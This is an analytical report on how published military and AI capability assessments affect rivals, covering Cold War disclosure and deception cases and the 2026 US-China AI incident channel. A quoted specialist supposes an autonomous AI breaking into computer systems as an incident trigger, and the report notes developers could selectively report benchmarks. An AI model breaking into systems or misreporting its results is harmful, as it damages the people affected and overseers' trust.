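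Iraq before the 2003 war is a harsher example. The office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Inspections thorough enough to prove that the programmes had ended would have helped his enemies find him. He obstructed the inspections, and senior American officials took this as a sign that he still had weapons. A rival that refuses to disclose something may be hiding weakness or its leader's whereabouts.

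Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Their evidence is strongest where records show officials discussing the trade-off, as in the Iraqi recordings and British cabinet papers.

AI should be a difficult case by their criteria. They expect the trade-off to be severe when a capability is quick to produce, resembles civilian technology and sits alongside other secrets. Large data centres are easy to spot, but a training run inside one looks much like any other computing from outside. Inspectors who got close enough to tell the difference might also learn about research methods, security arrangements and the model itself. Rivals can test released models themselves, much as satellites let the superpowers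 count each other's missile silos. A limit on what developers release might therefore need no inspectors, though a limit on what they build would.

### Disclosing less, or to fewer people

The trade-off sometimes eases. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. The second round of talks produced a narrower scheme. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles made there. Both sides came to see the risk as tolerable and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Another reason for the agreement was that, after Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were exaggerating the danger of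 inspections. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues more broadly that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

An AI developer could imitate the sensor by publishing only aggregate results, such as whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold or what share of a set of tasks it had completed. It would keep back the prompts, transcripts and training methods. But the Americans could read the sensor themselves, while a rival would have to rely on the developer's report. That report would have all the problems that Fearon found in announcements of strength, and the less detail it included, the less a rival could check.

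Trusted testers could look at everything and report only whether a developer had kept to a limit. In principle this removes the trade-off, but Coe and Vaynman warn that in practice both sides must trust the tester to report cheating and keep everything else secret. American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection team in Iraq, as a suspicious government would expect. Embedded evaluators may therefore work between two American companies under the same laws, but it is much harder to think of a tester that both Washington and Beijing would allow into their leading laboratories.

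Governments can also share information privately. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not set one up. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and said afterwards that the dialogue now existed. Bessent had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The talks did not cover export controls on chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

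Days later, at a summit in Washington, the leaders agreed to the dialogue and a channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House text, which describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". Apart from Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", the text closely matches the Chinese version in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, neither government explained what would count as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it.

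Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree when to tell each other. He thinks an obvious trigger would be an autonomous AI breaking into computer systems in either country. A quick call could stop the affected country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the call would not reveal how fast a laboratory is advancing, so it would not shorten the lag that makes pacing hard to sustain.

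The agreement also isn't good evidence that publication produces restraint. The two leaders discussed the idea in May, two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure can't have started it, though it may have added urgency. Neither government promised to slow down. Trump said that a country so far ahead does not want to share, and twelve days before Bessent's proposal, three American agencies accused Chinese firms of training their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

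A more promising element came up in November, before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Each side could then better interpret the other's published scores without handing over any results of its own. There is some reason to withhold those results. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, small gaps are the dangerous ones to reveal when the race is decisive.

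## The case that states publish in order to steer their rivals

The third view differs from the first two in treating a rival's reaction as the purpose of publication, not a side effect. On this view, a government chooses what to show, and when, because it wants its rival to back down, spend money in the wrong place or give up a contest as hopeless. If so, rivals never see a fair sample of what the publisher can do. This also complicates the argument about racing, since a rival that starts spending heavily after a publication may be doing what the publisher wanted.

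### When a secret is worth giving up

Some military capabilities, unlike tanks, may stop working once an adversary knows about them, usually because they exploit a weakness that the adversary could repair. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these capabilities clandestine. One example is the cyber and electronic techniques that the United States has allegedly used to stop North Korean missiles before launch. North Korea could fix the flaws that these techniques exploit if it knew what they were.

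A state that hides such a capability cannot use it to deter anyone, and it creates the danger that Fearon saw in private information. Demonstrating the capability is more convincing than announcing it, but may show the rival which weakness to repair.

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that in a long peacetime competition, the political gain from revealing a secret military capability can be worth the military loss. Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long expect a state to reveal a capability more readily if the state has other ways to do the same job, and if it doubts that the adversary could produce a countermeasure.

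The two conditions multiply. Suppose a capability would be worth 100 points in a war. The expected loss from revealing it is 100 points, times the share of its job that nothing else could do, times the chance that the adversary fixes the weakness in time.

| | 90% chance of a fix | 10% chance of a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else can do the job | 90 | 10 |
| Other means can do 80% of the job | 18 | 2 |

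A political gain worth 20 points would justify revealing the capability in every case except the first. Either condition alone can be enough.

Green and Long give a Cold War example of each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets seemed able to repair the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so Washington kept the programme secret. In 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet voice traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

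The argument is mainly about peacetime. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast, Austin Long says that in a major war a state will simply use what it has. In a crisis, a rival that learns of its own weakness may back down, fix it and return to the dispute two years later. Revealing a capability in peacetime can influence what the rival builds, and Long thinks the gains from doing so are easier to keep.

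### Hunting Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main evidence is the American effort to track the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States was very good at this, and American officials had good reason to keep the ability secret. They valued it as a warning of Soviet preparations for war, which they had few other ways to get, and they feared that the Soviets would build quieter submarines if they found out. But John Walker, a Soviet spy in the US Navy, and his accomplices revealed it to Moscow. The Soviet Union built missiles with a much longer range and kept its submarines closer to home, where its own forces could protect them. The Americans took years to recover part of their ability to track them.

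By the 1980s, American officials were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, whatever they learned. In public testimony to Congress, senior admirals now discussed America's ability to track Soviet submarines. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military and industrial strength, so that they would decide it was too high to climb.

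This is good support for the claim about when states reveal capabilities, since American openness grew as the expected Soviet response weakened, as the theory predicts. There is much less support for the claim that revealing them works. Long judges the public statements "fairly effective", but the clearest Soviet reaction followed a leak to spies rather than a publication. The leak may not fully explain that reaction, because long-range missiles take years to design and, as Holmes (2020) notes in *Article Review 145*, staying close to home suited a longstanding Soviet preference for defence. Admirals who tell Congress how well they hunt submarines are usually also asking for money, so they might have given much the same testimony without a Soviet audience.

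### Showing the effect and hiding the method

A state can sometimes avoid the trade-off by revealing what a capability does but not how it works. Holmes's example is a navy that shows it can hit a ship from hundreds of miles away but keeps the technical details of the missile and its sensors secret. This leaves room for bluffing, because most observers judge by appearances. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who observed that Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae in plain view. American ships were better but looked less impressive, because their missiles sat inside the hull.

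Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, an exchange about Green and Long's article, raise the further problem of technological diffusion. Diffusion can give the capability itself to several adversaries, whereas a countermeasure removes the publisher's advantage over only one. A state may safely show its main adversary a capability that the adversary can't counter, and still regret it when a third country builds the same thing. Hiding the method helps only partly, because imitators have to work it out for themselves but still learn that the problem can be solved, which is often the most useful thing to know before committing money to it.

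### Making a rival spend

In *Selective Disclosure* (2020), Mahnken, a former Pentagon planner, goes further than Green and Long, who ask when a secret is worth giving up. He asks how the United States could use disclosures to provoke reactions that hurt its rivals, particularly wasteful spending. He quotes George Keyworth, Ronald Reagan's science adviser, as saying "There's no deterrence in a black program", meaning a secret one.

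According to Mahnken, a government deciding what to reveal should ask how much the rival cares about the capability and how the rival's bureaucracy will respond. It should also ask how much time and effort a countermeasure would take, and how quickly the government itself could move on to something new. The best capabilities to reveal are those that worry the rival, take years of expensive work to counter and already have a successor on the way.

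The weapon or project a government reveals need not be very useful, or even real. The government might display a weapon that is nearly obsolete, suggest that a distant project is almost ready, or hint at a breakthrough that never happened. Mahnken proposes searching the Pentagon's cancelled projects for suitable material. His precedent is the Soviet MiG-25 interceptor and SA-5 anti-aircraft missile, which were built at great expense to counter fast, high-flying American aircraft. Most of those aircraft never entered service. The American bombers that did enter service flew low, and neither Soviet weapon was much good against them. But the Americans had begun the high-flying aircraft because they wanted them, so the example shows that a rival can waste money on a dead end, but not that another state can deliberately make it do so.

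Mahnken himself sees serious obstacles. Weapons programme managers want publicity to protect their funding, security officers want silence, and only someone as senior as the defence secretary can overrule both. A government also needs to know its rival well. Mahnken says the United States needed decades of effort to understand Soviet decision-making in any depth, and that it understands China and Russia much less well today.

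### The stealth aircraft

Mahnken's most important cases are the F-117 attack aircraft and the B-2 bomber. Their shape made them very hard to detect by radar, which threatened a huge Soviet investment in air defence. Even after intercontinental missiles arrived, the Soviet Union spent about 15% of its military budget on air defence, roughly as much as on its navy. American strategists hoped that stealth would make Moscow spend still more on defending its airspace and less on offensive weapons. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was open about this in his 1987 report to Congress, writing that American bombers had already forced the Soviets to invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in air defence, and that stealth would make much of it obsolete.

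The public learned about the aircraft in stages:

- June 1975: the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Pentagon was paying for work on an aircraft that could escape radar.
- August 1980: Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced a technology that "alters the military balance significantly".
- October 1983: the F-117 entered service in secret.
- June 1986: the Air Force published the B-2's overall cost, after members of Congress complained that secrecy was shielding the programme from scrutiny.
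- November 1988: the Pentagon unveiled the F-117 on the 10th and displayed the B-2 on the 22nd.

American politics explains much of this timing. Brown spoke during a presidential campaign, when the Carter administration was under attack for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The F-117 would also soon need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of playing politics with the announcement, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the aircraft. The United States did want to impose costs on the Soviet Union, but there is little sign that it chose these dates for their effect on Moscow.

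Mahnken reports that after the F-117 entered service, the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8% a year to pay for new radars, missiles and interceptors. The figure comes from Peter Westwick's history of stealth. In a later article, *Selective Disclosure* (2021), Mahnken counts the unveiling of the two aircraft among the successes of the American approach.

The F-117 entered service five years before the Pentagon unveiled it, so the unveiling cannot have started an increase that began when the aircraft was deployed. Brown's announcement or the press reports might have started it. Espionage might have too, since the FBI discovered in 1981 that a Hughes engineer had sold the Soviets information about the B-2's radar. The United States was also fielding other weapons that had to get past Soviet air defences, including air-launched cruise missiles and a revived B-1, which entered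 service in 1986. These gave the Soviets good reason to buy new radars and interceptors whether or not they knew about stealth.

A 1985 American intelligence estimate found that the Soviets knew of the plans for stealth aircraft but would remain vulnerable to them for at least a decade, because of poor sensors and slow development. In 1988, according to Green and Long, the CIA wrote that it had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Moscow may have been wasting its money on conventional air defences, as the Americans hoped, or the extra spending may have had little to do with stealth.

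Green and Long suggest that deception helped. French intelligence had obtained a list of Western technology the KGB wanted, and the United States allegedly used it to feed the Soviets misleading details about stealth. Much of this relies on the account of a former CIA official who was one of the campaign's chief architects and so had an interest in calling it a success. There is reasonable evidence that stealth worried the Soviet Union, but poor evidence that announcing it changed Soviet spending.

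### The Homing Overlay test

The second case involves an outright plan to deceive. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the United States tested whether an interceptor could destroy an incoming nuclear warhead by crashing into it. The first three tests, beginning in February 1983, all failed. After the fourth, in June 1984, officials reported that the interceptor had found, tracked and destroyed its target. The result looked like the first proof that a defence against intercontinental missiles was within reach.

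The Pentagon had planned to blow up the target if an interceptor passed close enough, so that a miss would look like a hit. The testers never did so, because the first three interceptors flew too wide. For the fourth test they removed the explosive, so the collision was real, but they illuminated the target, which made it easier for the interceptor's infrared sensors to find.

The plan began as a way to stop the Soviet Union from learning how American missile defence was really progressing. Later the aim was to make the Soviets spend money on building their own defences and countering the American ones. The Pentagon abandoned it for several reasons. After two bad misses, nobody could plausibly present the system as highly reliable. Officials also worried that if the Soviets discovered the bluff, they would begin to doubt American technology in general. The deception was also hard to manage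 and took up staff whom the programme's managers wanted for other work.

Mahnken's evidence of a Soviet reaction is a recollection by Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Dobrynin wrote that the leadership believed America's "great technical potential" had "scored again", and that it treated Reagan's statement as a real threat. That statement was Reagan's announcement of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to build a shield against missiles. He made it in March 1983, more than a year before the successful test, so the test can't have created the fear Dobrynin described, though it may have deepened it.

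The fear also does not show that the deception achieved its purpose, which was to make the Soviets spend. Mahnken cites no Soviet programme or budget increase that followed the test. He says that Soviet leaders found an expensive contest in missile defence unattractive because they knew their economy was weak. That reluctance might have made them readier to negotiate.

A state that deceives a rival in public also deceives everyone else watching. A 1993 headline in *The New York Times* said the rigged test had fooled Congress as well as the Kremlin. A democracy that regularly used Mahnken's methods would have to mislead the legislators who fund its weapons, or trust many of them with the secret.

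Mahnken does not expect the Cold War approach to transfer easily to China. The Soviet economy was so much smaller than the American one that the United States could provoke a contest, spend more on it than the Soviets did, and still come out ahead. Against China, each dollar the United States spends would have to cost Beijing considerably more. China also practises selective disclosure. It revealed its DF-21D anti-ship missile gradually, and Mahnken thinks this made its adversaries doubt their position without alarming them into a strong response.

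### Revealing a capability during a crisis

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a CSIS report, Jensen and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful than Green and Long about revealing secrets in a crisis. They built a formal model of an aggressor and a defender that each see their rivalry as zero-sum, and identify three situations in which revealing a secret capability is rational.

- Reveal to substitute: a state is much stronger than its rival realises, and shows a new capability instead of applying direct military pressure. The rival has to notice the display and understand what it implies.
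- Reveal to reduce risk: the two sides are about equal, but one is gambling, perhaps because its leaders are in trouble at home and think they are already losing. The other shows a new capability to make them reconsider.
- Reveal to compensate: a state's forces have performed badly in some other war, and it shows new technology to stop rivals from marking down its strength.

In a Chinese air and naval quarantine of Taiwan, the first situation would apply only if the United States was confident of having the advantage, alone or with allies. The second would apply if the two sides were closely matched and Chinese leaders seemed to be gambling. Washington might then reveal a new technology while sending fewer ships and bombers than it otherwise would. In both situations, the immediate aim would be to gain time for a settlement. Long's objection still applies, since China could use the same time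 to develop a countermeasure. Mahnken also doubts that unveiling a new weapon during a crisis would outweigh the political reasons for the conflict.

Jensen and colleagues deduce their conclusions from the model's assumptions, partly because states conceal and exaggerate their strength, which makes the historical record unreliable. That is a fair reason, but deduction doesn't show whether leaders behave as the model predicts. The three situations cover a state that is stronger than its rival, one that is about equal and one that looks weaker than it is, so with some ingenuity an analyst could fit almost any disclosure into one of them afterwards.

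In the third situation, Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons more than the United States does in the coming years, because Ukraine has destroyed some of Russia's newest formations with old Western equipment. A run of Russian displays would fit that forecast but not confirm it, since Russia was already showing off new weapons before those losses. Vladimir Putin unveiled a set of new nuclear delivery systems in March 2018, four years before the full-scale invasion.

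Whether China revealed a new weapon would depend on which conflicts its leaders had been watching. If American difficulties with drones in the Middle East had convinced them that the United States was weaker than they thought, they would have little reason to reveal anything. If they were more impressed by how the United States helped blunt Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, they might show the weapon to discourage American intervention. Outsiders could not conclude anything from China's silence without knowing which lesson its leaders had drawn.

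### Faking progress in AI

Montgomery (2019) argues that states have more reason to stage demonstrations when a technology is new and nobody is sure what it can do in war. AI fits that description, and it is also easier to misrepresent than an aircraft. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a state could fake an advance in AI fairly easily. Other countries might then spend heavily trying to match something that can't be done. Cummings concludes that a reputation for AI prowess may matter as much as the prowess itself. Satellites eventually exposed Khrushchev's missile boasts, but they would be little help in detecting a faked advance in AI.

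Rivals can test released models themselves, so the warning applies mainly to models that developers hold back, such as Mythos under its restricted release. With released models, selective reporting is a more realistic worry than an invented score. Without stating anything false, a developer can allow its model many attempts at each problem and publish only the benchmarks on which it did best.

Green and Long's trade-off is also especially severe for an AI model that finds flaws in software. Each flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone repairs it, so a developer or government wanting to keep the flaws for its own use could publish how many the model had found and withhold the details. That would protect the capability, but rivals would be unable to tell an honest claim from a bluff.

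However, a bluff about AI would probably do less damage to its victim than Cummings suggests. AI has advanced so quickly that a rival which chased an exaggerated claim might well have reached the real capability a year or two later. The rival could also reuse more of what it paid for. A country that buys chips and trains engineers to match a model that doesn't exist can use them to build other models, whereas the Soviet Union could do little with an interceptor built for bombers that never came.

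## The case that published assessments change little

The racing, restraint and steering views all assume that governments take published assessments seriously enough to act on them. Sceptics doubt this because they think leaders judge a rival by what it does, how its leader comes across in person and what their own spies report. They also think domestic politics influences leaders more than published assessments do. Leaders may still quote published figures that suit them, which makes the figures look like a cause of their decisions.

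The claim that published assessments change little is hard to test, because a leader who ignores a report leaves no record of doing so. The best historical evidence concerns what leaders paid attention to when they had every kind of information available, including secret counts of weapons.

### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), studied how governments decide whether an adversary is set on expansion, is merely waiting for opportunities or is content with things as they are. She tested three explanations:

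- Capabilities: observers infer intentions from weapons, and grow more suspicious as the adversary's forces grow relative to their own.
- Behaviour: observers rely on costly actions other than arming, such as invading a neighbour or signing a binding treaty.
- Selective attention, her own theory: leaders notice what fits their expectations and what is vivid, especially their impressions from personal meetings. Intelligence services rely on what they know best, which is usually the adversary's arsenal.

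Yarhi-Milo drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews. For each case she checked whether opinions changed when a theory predicted they would, and whether people gave the reasons it predicted. The table summarises the cases as she described them in a 2013 article on the same research.

| Case | Adversary's estimated strength | Leaders' view of its intentions | Intelligence view |
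|---|---|---|---|
| Britain on Germany, 1934–39 | Rose from far weaker than Britain to stronger | Divided until Germany occupied Czechoslovakia in March 1939 | Followed the pace of German rearmament |
| Carter administration on the Soviet Union, 1977–80 | Rising | Divided throughout | More alarmed as the military balance shifted |
| Second Reagan administration on the Soviet Union, 1985–88 | Still rising | Reagan and his secretary of state reassured by mid-1988 | Unchanged until mid-1989 |

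Under Carter, American estimates showed that by 1980 or 1981 the Soviets would be able to destroy about four-fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos. Such figures could have supported the warnings of Zbigniew Brzezinski, the hawkish national security adviser, but the table he gave Carter in February 1978 sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, and left out Soviet weapons. Carter came round to Brzezinski's view only after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which he took partly as a personal betrayal by Leonid Brezhnev, whom he had met six months earlier. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, had seen the same estimates and the invasion, but still regarded the Soviets as opportunists.

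The Reagan case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that measured capabilities drive mistrust. The estimates showed Soviet forces still growing, yet Reagan stopped thinking of the Soviet Union as expansionist. He attributed this change to the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, Mikhail Gorbachev's domestic reforms and his own liking for Gorbachev after four summits. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had far less contact with Soviet leaders and never changed his mind.

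The British case should have been the easiest for the capabilities theory to explain, because the military balance changed so much and so fast. Britain's military chiefs and Neville Chamberlain judged Germany by different methods, and both were badly wrong. The chiefs did reason from the numbers, and concluded in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but Chamberlain relied on his meetings with Hitler and thought him a man who would keep his word.

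This is strong evidence that leaders don't infer a rival's aims from its arsenal, but Yarhi-Milo studied beliefs about intentions, not decisions about what to build. Brzezinski told Carter that he did not know why the Soviets were arming, but that their new capabilities still mattered for American security. In 1938 Britain's military chiefs advised that the country could not defend Czechoslovakia, which limited Chamberlain's choices whatever he thought of Hitler. Yarhi-Milo accepts that an arms build-up makes leaders ask what an adversary wants and affects which policies are open to them. A missile count could therefore change a president's defence budget without changing his opinion of Moscow.

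Her cases also involve mostly secret assessments. A president who pays little attention to his own intelligence service's figures seems unlikely to be moved by a rougher public version. But publications also reach legislators, journalists and voters, who have no access to the secret figures. And if leaders respond to vivid information, a parade of new missiles or an AI model that anyone can try should matter much more than a table of scores. All three cases are of democracies judging dictatorships, because that is where the archives are open, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing judges the Pentagon.

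### Why the same report convinces one reader and not another

Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that decision-makers fit new information into their existing beliefs, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in those beliefs. He cites an experiment in which participants briefly saw playing cards, some in the wrong colours, such as black diamonds. They took longer to recognise these cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones.

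Jervis did not think this was necessarily irrational, since nobody should abandon a well-supported belief because of one awkward fact, and a government also has to allow for deception. He points out that Winston Churchill, whose theory about Germany was right, was no more open-minded than Chamberlain, because both men fitted each ambiguous piece of news into the theory they already held.

Suppose a report is twice as likely to appear if a rival is weak as if it is strong. Once it appears, someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the rival was weak should think 18%, and someone who thought 90% should think 95%. Both have reasoned correctly, and they still disagree almost completely. Disagreement after a publication is therefore poor evidence that anyone has ignored it. Similarly, when the CIA opened its Soviet evidence to the outside hawks of Team B in 1976, the two groups read the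 same files differently, which is poor evidence that either group ignored them.

But five independent reports of this kind should move the first reader from 10% to 78%. A strong prior belief alone doesn't justify hardly moving after all five. A good reason would be that the reports aren't independent, since the fifth adds little to the first if they all leave out the same thing.

Jervis thought decision-makers err more often by being too closed to new information than by being too open to it. He also thought people can more easily absorb contradictory information without changing their general view when it reaches them bit by bit. This is a problem for regular publications, such as an annual warhead count or a frequently updated index, because a reader can explain away each small piece of news. One of his remedies was for decision-makers to settle beforehand what evidence would count against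 their beliefs.

### Talk of China catching up in AI

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, argues in a 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk that published AI evaluations have had little effect. Chinese models have consistently ranked behind American ones in evaluations over the past year, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Yet Qian finds that Americans keep describing China as catching up or even winning, and use this to argue against regulating AI at home.

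During Qian's visit to Washington, several people said that the United States should widen its lead so that it could slow down more comfortably. When Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Jervis warned about this. Without an agreed threshold, no score could show that the lead was large enough.

Qian traces the fear to six beliefs about China's advantages. Three concern what goes into AI: talent, electricity and data. The other three concern what happens to models afterwards: commercial success, the use of open-weight models, and how widely people adopt AI. People who accept that America has the best models can then argue that it has no other advantage and can't afford to risk this one. Qian's replies about the inputs are these:

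- Talent: of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power to offer.
- Electricity: China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and China is short of the advanced chips that would turn more power into useful computing.
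- Data: Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Progress also depends increasingly on specialised data for later stages of training, where China's industry is less developed.

The argument about chips is the strongest, because it explains why China could not quickly use its other advantages to overtake. The figures on talent are weaker evidence, because they follow people who had already moved to America and miss those who never left China. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, but staying within months of the leaders with so few people could equally be a sign of how good those people are.

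"Numbers are useful, but they don't drive decisions," Qian concludes. Qian thinks anxiety about losing a race drives them, and that it leads people to pick out the evidence that confirms it.

The way Americans have used the numbers gives this some support. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, and reports that many people declared China had caught up when DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025. It also quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, who said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that every month therefore counted. Sacks used a gap much like the one Qian finds reassuring to argue for speed. A sceptic would say that he had found a number to suit his policy. But on the racing view, a narrow lead should make the leader hurry, so his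 remark is consistent with either explanation.

Published assessments also disagree with one another. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cites experts and recent reports, including one from a Stanford institute, that say China appears to be erasing the American lead this year. Americans who worry about China may have read those reports. A country can also be behind on every test and still be catching up, so indices that show China behind contradict talk of it catching up only if the gap has stopped shrinking.

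The best evidence against Qian comes from July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast that week, Aqib Zakaria said that everyone in the American AI community was now a little afraid, because the release had shattered the belief that America was pulling further ahead. If he was right, American specialists had been following the measurements closely enough to feel safe, and a new result changed their minds within days. By September Kimi K3 had slipped to ninth behind newer American models, but a Korea Times headline was still about China closing the gap.

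One podcast, one headline and one government decision are weak evidence, but they fit Yarhi-Milo's account better than a blanket claim that publication changes nothing. A striking release that people could try for themselves caused immediate alarm, and there was no comparable relief as its ranking fell.

### When ignoring an index is reasonable

People may set aside a capability index for the good reason that it doesn't measure what they care about. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford argues that a lead depends on the user and the task. Some users need a strong model they can run on their own computers without the developer's permission. For them, an open-weight Chinese model may do something no American product can, even if it scores lower. An essay in American Affairs adds that Americans tend to measure the race by frontier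 benchmarks and data centres, and rarely by what China emphasises, such as how widely AI spreads and what people do with it.

Military planners have especially good reason to give an index little weight when they estimate, for example, the strength of China's armed forces. How useful a model is to an army depends on how many copies the army can run, what data its sensors can supply and whether officers change how they work. A country whose models are six months behind could put them into service years earlier than its rival. An index also leaves out any model that a government or company has kept secret.

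This defence is much weaker in the argument about pacing, where the main worry is which country will first build a model with some dangerous new ability. General capability is fairly close to what matters there. Abundant electricity or eager customers would help China overtake during an American slowdown only if it could turn them into better models in that time.

An index of model scores also leaves out computing power, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much of it as China. Dismissing the scores because they omit Chinese electricity, while ignoring American chips, is a selective use of evidence. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translation of a discussion in Beijing, Yao Shunyu of Tencent considers both. He says that China has strong advantages in electricity and infrastructure, but names chip production, and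 above all the lithography machines that print circuits, as a main bottleneck.

### Experiments that vary what players know

History doesn't show what a leader would have done without a particular report. An experiment can give better evidence by putting people in the same crisis and changing only what they know about the rival.

*Algorithmic Stability* (2024) describes two such games, which the think tank CSIS ran in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally Orange was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The organisers had scripted Purple's moves so that it would escalate whatever the players did. They randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that one group also got an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its military and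 government. The other group knew that Purple had such AI but not how Purple used it.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. In the second, Purple attacked Orange's bases, and players chose a military response and a part of Purple's command network to target. In the third, Purple launched heavy conventional attacks on both countries and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

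Most comparisons between the groups showed no statistically significant difference. Both chose similar mixes of options and similar targets, escalated to similar average levels and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. The exception was the third round, when players who did not know about Purple's AI chose a heavier conventional attack, while the informed group kept to limited strikes. The uninformed players hoped a decisive blow would end the fighting and make up for what they didn't know. There was a hint of the same pattern in the first round, where 60% of the uninformed group's choices were at level 3, against 36% of the informed group's. CSIS suggests that the uninformed players were probing Purple to find out what it could do.

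The experiment was too small for its many null results to support the sceptics' case. With about 15 players on each side, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was very large, such as 25% of one group choosing an option and 75% of the other. Players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so their choices were not fully independent, which made the effective sample even smaller. The one positive result is also weak evidence, because CSIS reports about six main comparisons. If knowledge made no difference, six independent tests at the 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

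If the result is real, it favours the restraint view, since the players who knew more did less damage. But the games compared informed players with uninformed ones and did not vary how strong Purple was, so they can't show how people react to learning that a rival is ahead. CSIS itself recommends testing more levels of capability.

A much larger study found clearer effects. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had 580 players in 115 teams act as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a crisis with an equally matched rival. Some teams learned that they had a way to hack the rival's nuclear control systems. Some learned that their own systems were vulnerable. Others learned both things or neither.

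Schneider and colleagues found that fear of being hacked did not immediately tempt teams to use nuclear weapons first, although many experts had predicted it would. Teams that could hack their rival took the greatest risks. They were more willing to attack its nuclear forces and to put their own on alert. Teams that were vulnerable to hacking tended to let lower-ranking commanders or automated systems launch weapons, which raises the risk of an accident.

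Information about capabilities can change decisions, at least in a game. However, these teams had received a secret, specific advantage that they could use at once, which a published benchmark score does not provide. The study suggests that news of a rival's weakness may be more dangerous than news of its strength. *Hawks Become Us*, which draws on five surveys in the United States, China and Russia, similarly links a sense that one's own country is stronger to more hawkish attitudes and a greater sense of threat. If that holds for AI, Americans who read that they are ahead would not necessarily relax, which might explain part of what puzzles Qian.

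### What role-players can show about governments

A study's result can depend on its method. *Evidence of the unthinkable* used a survey experiment and an online wargame called SIGNAL to test whether nuclear weapons tailored to particular uses make escalation more likely. They did in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the game. One possible reason is that survey respondents react to a single fact, while players have many other things to consider. Governments have even more to consider, so a survey probably exaggerates the effect of a published figure.

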